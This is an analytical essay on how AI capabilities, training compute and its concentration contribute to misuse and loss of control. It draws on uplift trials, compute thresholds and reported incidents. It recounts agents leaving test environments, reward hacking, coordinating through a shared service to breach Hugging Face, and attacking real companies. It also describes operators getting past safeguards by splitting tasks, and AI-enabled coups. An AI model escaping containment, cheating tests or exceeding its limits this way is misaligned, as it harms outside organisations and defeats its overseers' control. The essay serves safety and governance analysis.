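The strongest evidence for crossing the higher threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent experts estimated that plans of this kind would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

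The exercise had only six teams, and none worked without the model, so it does not measure uplift directly. It suggests that AI can cancel the advantage of specialist knowledge, at least on paper. The model also had weaknesses that a real project would expose. In the chemical weapons tests, participants caught arithmetic errors and over-optimistic plans, and the model presented figures it had made up as confidently as ones it had looked up. It was poor at generating new ideas, and users with more expertise got more out of it.

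That last finding matters because a modest uplift for skilled groups can add more risk than a large one for novices. If 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack and AI doubles that chance, the expected number of attacks rises by 0.1. If ten trained teams each have a 1 in 20 chance and AI raises it by half, the expected number rises by 0.25. These figures are invented, but they show why a trial showing little uplift for novices offers only limited reassurance.

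Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that detect requests about advanced biology and can pass them to a weaker model. Both versions have the same underlying capability, but a malicious user of Fable 5 should get much less of it. Whether a capability contributes to misuse therefore depends on who can use it. Anthropic thinks a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected version, for instance by stealing it, but does not believe such states are prioritizing this. It rates the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

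These are Anthropic's judgements about its own product. The company has a commercial reason to play down the danger and perhaps also a reason to advertise how powerful its models are. Its admission that Mythos 5 helps capable attackers is more credible than a reassurance would be, because Anthropic restricted what it sells as a result. However, outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests.

### When the model can carry out the attack

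Every technical stage of a cyberattack can take place on a computer, so an AI model can both give advice and do the work itself. This mostly removes the gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it, which held back the laboratory novices.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. A range tests whether a model can get through a long chain of stages, which is the part of the formula that written tests leave out. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the success rate is weak evidence of how a model would do against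 a well-guarded target.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it named GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. The operators got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security firm. Some of the login details the model listed as obtained did not work.

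The capability was certainly part of how the campaign happened, but it is harder to say what would have happened without it. States were spying on companies long before language models existed, and this group could have hired more people or used another model. AI most likely increased the scale of the campaign by letting a few operators attack more organisations at once. In the formula's terms, it mainly raised the number of attempts. The harm was stolen information, which is far less than a catastrophe, and most of what is publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic.

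### The attacker's intent

Grey and Segerie write that in misuse an AI system may work exactly as designed, but "human intent creates the risk". Many people would go further and say that the attacker's intent is the real cause and AI is just a tool. This view is close to the free-human-act argument, which is more useful for assigning blame than for working out how to prevent harm.

Because the formula multiplies attempts by the chance of success, the harm can't be split into a share due to intent and a share due to capability, just as a field's area can't be split into shares due to length and width. Aum Shinrikyo had intent, money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. If it had overcome whatever stopped it, it might have killed far more people with the same intent.

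The argument is right that making something easier adds little harm when very few people want to do it. Anthropic relies partly on this when it calls the risk from new weapons low, since it sees no sign that the states able to steal its model are trying to. But intent can change much faster than anyone can withdraw a capability, especially once people can download the model and keep it. A government that relies on a lack of attackers depends on something it doesn't control and can only partly observe.

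### The same help from somewhere else

In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), biosecurity experts say that chatbots gave them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reply that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The companies are making a substitution argument. If an attacker could get the same help from a library, removing the chatbot would change nothing, so the chatbot is not a cause in any sense that matters for policy.

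The right standard of comparison is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. A model's answer can sound alarming without adding any risk.

Public information, however, may not fully substitute for a model that finds it, explains it and fits it to the user's problem. In the two trials of novices, the control groups could use the whole internet except AI. People with AI were still four times as accurate on the computer-based tasks, so the internet was clearly not a substitute on those tasks, though it came much closer in the laboratory. The microbiologist David Relman told the New York Times that a chatbot had answered questions he "hadn’t thought to ask", which a search engine seldom does. This is one expert's anecdote, and other experts still say that an actual attack would take considerable skill.

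The argument is stronger when the substitute is a rival's AI model, as in the case of the two interchangeable models. Each developer can then truthfully say that its own model makes no difference, even if the models together make a large difference.

Something similar happens over time if developers compare each new model with the ones already on the market. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI, and each of five successive models multiplies that chance by 1.2. Each model raises the chance only slightly over the last, but together they raise it to about 2.5%. Comparing a model with its predecessors makes sense for judging a single release, but judging whether AI capabilities contribute to misuse requires a comparison with a world without them. The internet-only groups are the closest to that world that anyone has measured.

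### Does an easier task create attackers?

Some people may want to cause mass harm but not try because they think it is hopeless. If AI makes it look possible, they may try. The number of attackers would then depend partly on AI's capabilities, which would do more than help people who would have tried anyway.

There is hardly any direct evidence that dangerous capabilities cause misuse. Zhang and colleagues write that a growing number of people could acquire enough rare knowledge to attempt harmful misuse. Their experiment supports a claim about how many people could try, but most people who could do something terrible never do. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI users were more likely to get started on the tasks, which suggests that AI makes it easier to begin. But the participants were paid volunteers who had already agreed to spend eight weeks in a laboratory, so the trial did not test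 whether AI makes people more likely to decide to do such work.

The trial also found that, over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Someone deciding whether to attempt an attack is in the same position as the people without AI. Overestimating AI could therefore lead to more attempts even where the real uplift is small. Most of those attempts would fail, and some would alert the police, so harm would not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of attempts.

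Some new users of a method would have attacked anyway by other means. A person who would otherwise have used a bomb might turn to a pathogen because AI made it seem feasible. The number of attackers would then stay the same, but a successful attack could do far more harm.

Forecasters seem to expect the risk of an outbreak to rise less than proportionally with uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity and virology experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. Respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a trial like Hong and colleagues' with roughly twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and in the same exercise respondents had predicted that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, about five times the rate the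 trial found.

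## Do dangerous capabilities cause loss of control or only make it possible?

In misuse, an attacker intends the harm and gets some of the necessary skill from the AI model. Loss of control involves no attacker, so the harmful behaviour has to come from the AI system, from mistakes by the people running it, or from both.

The simplest argument is that capability is a precondition for losing control, like the oxygen in the house fire. A model that can't get out of a test environment, hide what it is doing or resist a shutdown stays under human control however badly it behaves.

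*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the danger to a combination of superhuman capability, agency (planning and acting in pursuit of goals) and goals that people did not intend. On this view, capability is a precondition for loss of control but is not enough to cause it by itself. The paper proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals of its own. If capability alone led to loss of control, a Scientist AI would be no safer than an equally capable agent. The proposal is a research plan, so it illustrates the paper's view but does not test it.

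A formula like the one for misuse shows what else has to be present. If an AI agent's attempt at one task is a run, then

expected incidents = n × a × s × u,

where n is the number of runs, a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits, s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and u is the chance that nobody stops it before it does harm. Propensity determines a, capability and affordances together determine s, and oversight determines u. These factors multiply, as they do for misuse, so the formula gives no reason to single out propensity as the real cause.

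### An old tendency with new abilities

In 2016, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles and collected points. This is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward. In its technical report on a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI says all of today's leading language models do it too. In that incident, AI agents broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a test.

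AI models have tended to cheat for at least ten years, but their ability to cheat by breaking into a company is new. Capability is the factor that changed between 2016 and 2026, which makes it a cause in that comparison under Cheng and Novick's method. If we instead compare two equally capable models from 2026, any difference in their behaviour must come from their propensities or their surroundings.

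Greater capability may also make AI systems more inclined to misbehave. Bengio and colleagues cite experimental evidence that current systems become more prone to misalignment and deception as developers train them with more compute. If that holds generally, more capable models will try to exceed the limits set for them more often and succeed more often when they try, so capability would help cause loss of control as well as make it possible.

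### Accidents without a root cause

Safety engineers often deal with accidents in which no part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these engineers' methods to AI. The method is based on a theory called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and its procedure for finding hazards is called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

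In STAMP, safety means that a system stays within set limits. A controller keeps it there by acting on a process and observing the results. For example, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room by switching a heater on and off according to a thermometer. Suppose the thermometer hangs beside a draughty window. The room gets far too hot, even though the thermometer correctly measures the cold air beside the window, the thermostat correctly switches the heater on, and the heater works.

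An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and with what information. Next, the analyst identifies control actions, including failures to act, that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and asks how each could come about. The explanation may involve how the controller makes decisions, its model of the process, the process itself, or the sensors and other equipment that connect them.

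The method doesn't produce a single root cause because there often isn't one. Moving the thermometer, sealing the window or fitting a cut-out switch would each have kept the room from overheating. Blaming the thermometer would be arbitrary and would suggest that replacing it would help.

One fair objection is that a method that finds a dozen contributing factors doesn't show which matter most, and that a company could use it to spread the blame. Asking what would have happened without each factor does give at least a rough ranking. The method also covers less than the AI debate does. Barrett and colleagues worked out their version for a simple system with one controller. They leave out systems of many AI agents and do not address alignment or whether anyone should train more capable models.

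### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had started exchanging messages through a shared software service, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

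Capability was a precondition of this attack. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws both to leave the test environment and to enter Hugging Face's systems. Less capable models would not have left the test environment. But several other factors also contributed to the attack.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. According to METR, an agent with an impossible task searches widely for ways to cheat, which is how many agents found the shared service and then each other.

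The agents also kept going for a long time. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model of similar size. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join in the messages. Persistence is partly a capability, since it lets a model finish long tasks, and partly a propensity not to give up. Training that increases persistence can therefore cause both greater capability and worse behaviour.

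Training had also rewarded agents for going beyond their limits. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. OpenAI found that cheating and probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model.

A mistaken assumption gave the agents a motive. They had already found a way to work out the answers to their tasks, but the reasoning they wrote out as they worked indicates that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got those answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents would have got full marks if they had just submitted their answers, and most of them would probably have had no reason to attack anyone.

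Oversight failed well before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw agents exchanging messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

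In STAMP's terms, the sensor worked on 27 June and the staff could have stopped the run. But their understanding of the process was wrong, since they did not see what the messages meant. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The number of agents also mattered in a way the formula doesn't capture. The formula treats runs as independent, but these agents shared what they found. About 20% of the agents exchanging messages were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to extract files. Participation then rose quickly to more than 90%.

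### The same model in a different setting

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. Adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is the best evidence from the incident that capability was not sufficient, because the model's behaviour changed while its underlying abilities stayed the same.

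The result is still weak evidence about how large the effect would be elsewhere. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. The change of software may also have altered what the agents could do, not just what they tended to do. So the result shows that a model's setting matters, but not how much of the effect is due to propensity.

The propensity involved needn't be malicious. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". But METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help the group's effort to cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish the agents' "motives" and how training and deployment produced them.

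### Anthropic's open test environment

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into fictional computers. Anthropic told them that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

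In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It realised the company was real, but that didn't make it stop. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had written in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. In the last run, a research model broke into a company's application, later recognised that the target was real, and stopped.

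Advanced capability mattered much less here than in the Hugging Face breach. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and left the test environment through a connection that was already open. A considerably weaker model might have done the same. The people and the models also both wrongly believed that there was no internet connection. In STAMP's terms, two controllers had the same wrong picture of the process.

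Other factors contributed. Anthropic had set no limits on where the models could search, nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened, and the safeguards used in the public versions were off. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had been clear about which systems were in scope, and that its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

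Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is plausible for the research model but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. This explanation also suits Anthropic better, because it sells the models. METR was in talks with Anthropic about an outside review.

The low number of incidents is weak evidence about the models' propensities. Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but the relevant rate is how often a model attacked something real when the run had an open connection.

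### One test run 122 times

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Incident Report* that it tests what models can do by deliberately giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. In an incident at the institute from 25 to 28 July, AI agents carried out "sustained, unsanctioned activity" against real people and organisations (AISI, quoted in Willison, 2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

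Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused.

AISI listed five possible contributing factors. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they included the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of any instructions about what the agents must not do online. These permissive conditions may have been necessary, but they weren't sufficient, because in 112 of the 122 runs the agents took no unsanctioned action that AISI could find.

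Anthropic attributes much of its models' behaviour in its own incident to the false statement that they had no internet access. But AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose in its test, and the model still acted against real people. Such behaviour can therefore occur without that false statement, though the agents in AISI's test may still have treated those people as part of the exercise.

### Which change would have been enough?

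For each incident, the table gives a rough judgement of what would have happened if a single factor had been different. Nobody has rerun the incidents to test these judgements.

| Change | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without advanced hacking skills | Prevents it by this route | Probably changes little | Unclear |
| No route to the internet | Prevents it | Prevents them | Prevents it |
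| Clear limits in the instructions | Probably changes little | Probably prevents them | May prevent it |
| Safeguards of the public versions left on | Blocks many of the actions, perhaps enough to prevent it | Prevents them, according to Anthropic | May prevent it |
| Close monitoring by people ready to stop a run | Probably prevents it | Makes them less likely or shorter | May stop it sooner |

Removing internet access is the only change that would have prevented all of them. But that isn't always possible. AISI wanted to see what models do online, and OpenAI thought it had already removed access. When OpenAI closed one route, its agents found another within days. More capable models are likely to find more of the remaining routes, which makes restricting affordances less effective.

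Clear instructions might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's agents already had them. Each was told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, yet the agents put great effort into getting around this rule. Clear instructions help when a model would otherwise misunderstand its task, but much less when it is looking for a way to cheat.

Any one of several changes would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and the same is true of Anthropic's incidents. In AISI's incident, cutting off internet access is the only change that clearly would have worked. Every factor whose removal would have prevented an incident was a cause of it in the sense that matters for prevention, and in the Hugging Face breach that includes advanced capability. As with misuse, nobody can say what percentage of the harm was due to capability.

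These incidents are limited evidence about catastrophe because they are at most near misses. They all happened in tests that instructed models to hack, with safeguards deliberately turned off, and people regained control each time. But oversight did not end the Hugging Face attack. Many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity that led to its own investigation until 19 July.

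### Did the newer model try more often or just succeed more often?

Comparing models in the same setting removes some of these difficulties. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a later, entirely simulated experiment in which AISI measured how often models completed an attack that nobody had asked for, against targets outside the task. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

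A model completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds, so the rate of completed attacks is a × s in the formula. The figures could mean that the newer model is more inclined to misbehave, but they also fit very different explanations, as these invented examples show.

| Explanation | Model | Attempts the attack | Succeeds when it tries | Completes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same propensity, more capability | GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 73% | 29.2% |
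| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 15.75% | 6.3% |
| Same capability, worse propensity | GPT-6 Astra | 36.5% | 80% | 29.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.875% | 80% | 6.3% |

If the first explanation is right, the newer model's tendencies are no worse, and developers should concentrate on containing it. If the second is right, they should change how they train it. The completion rate depends on both capability and propensity, so it can't separate their effects.

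Researchers could separate a model's ability to carry out attacks from its willingness to do so by counting failed attempts as well as completed ones, and by instructing each model to carry out the same attack to see how often it succeeds. The separation would still be imperfect, because a more capable model may notice opportunities that a weaker one misses, and so may attempt more attacks without being any more willing to break rules.

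AISI's July incident is similarly hard to interpret. Mythos 5's 17 actions suggest that it was more inclined than the other models to exceed its limits, but it may also have been better at finding ways to do so. The number of actions also depends on how many of the 122 runs used Mythos 5.

By contrast, of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which suggests that propensity can improve as capability grows. This is weak evidence, because each model had a different task and Anthropic warns that the comparison was not controlled. Given this and the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite, it is unclear whether more capable models tend to behave better or worse. That probably depends on how developers train them.

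OpenAI has treated propensity as a reason to hold back a model. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The stated problem was what the model tended to do, which a dangerous-capability test alone could not have revealed. Capability may still have influenced the decision, since the same disobedience in a much weaker model would have been only a nuisance.

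### When control slips away slowly

The discussion so far has been about active loss of control, in which an AI system does something its operators did not allow. Barrett and colleagues distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They also distinguish a sudden takeover from a gradual one, in which threats and weaknesses build up, possibly over years. Passive loss of control is usually gradual, and capability has a different role in it.

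Suppose a power company lets an AI system balance its electricity network. The system does this well, so the company stops training engineers to do it by hand, and after fifteen years nobody is left who can. Then the system starts cutting off some customers without the company's authorisation. The directors can switch it off, but the whole region would lose power, so they leave it running. The system didn't have to escape, deceive anyone or resist a shutdown.

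Gradual loss of control is a problem for the precondition argument because it requires only the ordinary capability to do useful work cheaply and well. Tests for hacking or deception would miss this risk, and limits on dangerous capabilities would not prevent it.

Dependence is the more useful factor to change in this example. If the company had kept enough trained engineers, it could have switched off even a very capable system. Freezing the system's abilities after letting the engineers go would not have made it possible to switch the system off. But the company came to depend on the system because it was good at the job, so capability is a cause of the dependence, along with the savings on wages and the pressure from competitors.

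The evidence for large-scale, gradual loss of control consists mainly of arguments and scenarios, but METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a small-scale example of how oversight can come to depend on AI. The agents in the attack had left more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of their work, most of them very long. METR's team did not have time to read all this, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

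The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but could not rule it out and doubted that it would have noticed. The investigators chose to rely on the agents because they would otherwise have understood much less about what had happened. They could no longer fully check the work their conclusions depended on, even though nobody had taken control away from them.

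The two kinds of loss can also combine. Barrett and colleagues describe how a control system can degrade gradually until control is lost in a single event. If people rely on AI to monitor other AI, a model needs less capability to escape notice, because people are no longer watching closely.

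## Does compute, or its concentration in few hands, cause catastrophe?

The amount of compute used to train AI models can vary independently of who holds it. Fifty companies could each carry out enormous training runs, or one company could control all the compute and train only modest models.

### From computing power to harm

Large training runs matter because of the models they produce, and a capable model is equally useful to an attacker however much compute it took to train. Training compute is therefore at most an indirect cause of catastrophe.

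*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes how more compute could lead to greater harm. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its errors in training or testing, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. A more capable model may do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims nobody intended, and people are also likely to rely on it more.

The link from compute to loss is the strongest part of the chain. Researchers describe it with scaling laws, which a developer can check by training otherwise similar models with different amounts of compute. The link from loss to capability is weaker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that direct measures of performance such as loss improve continuously, while a capability may appear abruptly. A developer might predict its next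 model's loss quite well and still not know whether the model will be able to break into computers.

Comparing companies is a worse way to test the chain, because companies with the largest training runs can also afford to hire many of the best researchers. Money is a common cause of large runs and capable models, so the two would be somewhat correlated even if the extra compute did nothing. Pilz and colleagues accept that a company with plenty of compute may still fail to produce a powerful model.

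Compute also matters after training, because companies need it to run their models. More compute lets them run more copies for longer, which raises n, the number of runs in the formula for loss-of-control incidents, without changing the model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to run its products. A count of training compute leaves out the compute that runs the products.

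### A better model from a smaller run

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the old trend.

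Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of data, from which it learns general patterns, and then post-train it for particular uses. Most models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. From about September 2024, new techniques for training "reasoning" models improved post-training so much that developers could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, but with the new techniques $20 million and $2 million would have been enough. These figures are rough, and the saving depends on the benchmark.

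Although the largest training runs grew about fivefold every year in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-5 was an extreme case of this pattern. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform the best models from rival companies.

These comparisons cover only the final training run, so they don't show that compute has stopped mattering. OpenAI also needs compute for experiments, and its projected spending on all research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected larger training runs to return with GPT-6.

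Even the final run's compute is hard to measure, because when a large model generates training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's training compute belongs in the small model's total. GPT-5 is therefore only weak evidence against compute as a cause of capability. It is good evidence against judging capability by the size of the final run, since ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by that number alone would probably have put them in the wrong order.

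### The same capability gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain how capabilities spread. Let i be the money a company invests in training compute, b the number of operations it buys, and p the performance of the resulting model. Then

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h describes how much computing a dollar buys, and f_a describes how well algorithms turn computing into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more companies can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance each year, which also benefits the companies already ahead.

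Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every year. One company can spend $1 billion on a training run and another can spend $100 million (the figures are invented). The smaller company could match the larger one's current model in about three years and four months, but by then the larger company's $1 billion would buy what costs $10 billion today. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to follow this pattern, appearing first at the biggest investors and later spreading to others.

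How fast AI capabilities spread depends partly on algorithmic progress, and estimates of that progress differ a lot. Pilz and colleagues cite two analyses of image classifiers. One found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. The other, which ran to 2022, found that the compute needed halved every nine months.

If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, in three years it would take about 1.9 × 10^25 at the slower rate and about 6 × 10^24 at the faster one. The EU's threshold of 10^25 lies between these figures, so whether the later model would exceed it depends on which rate is right. Neither rate necessarily applies to language models, where new reasoning techniques cut the compute needed roughly tenfold within a short period.

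Others may not need to train their own model. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

A very large training run is close to necessary for being the first to have a new dangerous capability, but not for having it later. A limit on large runs would probably delay such a capability and so lower the risk over the next few years, and in that sense compute is a cause. But the limit would have less effect as algorithms improved, and developers would have a strong reason to look for improvements that got around it.

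### What the thresholds measure

An Nvidia A100, an AI chip introduced in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP) in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Ten thousand would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a 2023 American executive order that is no longer in force.

Nothing special happens to a model when its training compute passes either threshold. The thresholds are rather distant indicators of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" because it is further removed from risk than capabilities are, and capabilities are already an imperfect proxy.

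Heim and Koessler accept this and still defend the thresholds as an initial filter. Developers can easily calculate training compute and estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. A regulator can then decide which models to examine closely and use the results to decide what safeguards are necessary. A rough indicator may be good enough for this purpose, since flagging a harmless model leads only to an unnecessary examination. Missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a more serious error.

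*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives compute a larger role, as a trigger for pausing AI development, partly because tests for dangerous capabilities do not address unknown ways a model could fail. Compute does have an advantage here, since counting operations does not require guessing what will go wrong. But a pause is much more disruptive than an examination, so justifying one requires a stronger link between compute and danger, and the example of GPT-5 suggests that this link has weakened.

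Heim and Koessler recommended that compute thresholds count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much. But they also cited estimates that post-training improvements could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their advice is weaker now because developers have since increased post-training compute very quickly, so leaving it out could make a large difference. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, include post-training compute.

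The EU's threshold may also cover too many models. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter* say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page for the chapter that they wrote it assuming only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The threshold applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cite estimates that it will apply to hundreds within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

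Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to catch models above a fixed level of danger has reason to lower it as training becomes more efficient. Ordinary models will soon use as much compute as the best ones do now, so a regulator who wants to catch only the most advanced models has reason to raise it. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the chairs' complaint makes sense under the Act, but it does not show that models just above 10^25 FLOP are safe.

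### Who holds the compute?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is very concentrated by this measure, but the owners do not use all the compute themselves. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Google and Meta also use many of their chips to recommend content and advertisements.

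The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
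| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million on its main assumption, which would give these developers 38%. If new chips take longer to install, the total could be as low as 12 million and their share about half.

The share could grow quickly. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and expand a third faster than the world as a whole, reaching about 80% within five years. The companies may not be able to get chips that fast.

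It isn't always clear who "holds" compute. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI (now SpaceXAI). Anthropic can decide what the chips do, but the owner may be able to cut off its access. The user matters most for the danger that a developer misuses its own AI, though the owner may matter more for stopping that developer.

### How a small group could seize power

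Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Anyone seizing power illegally today needs the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the group would need far less human support.

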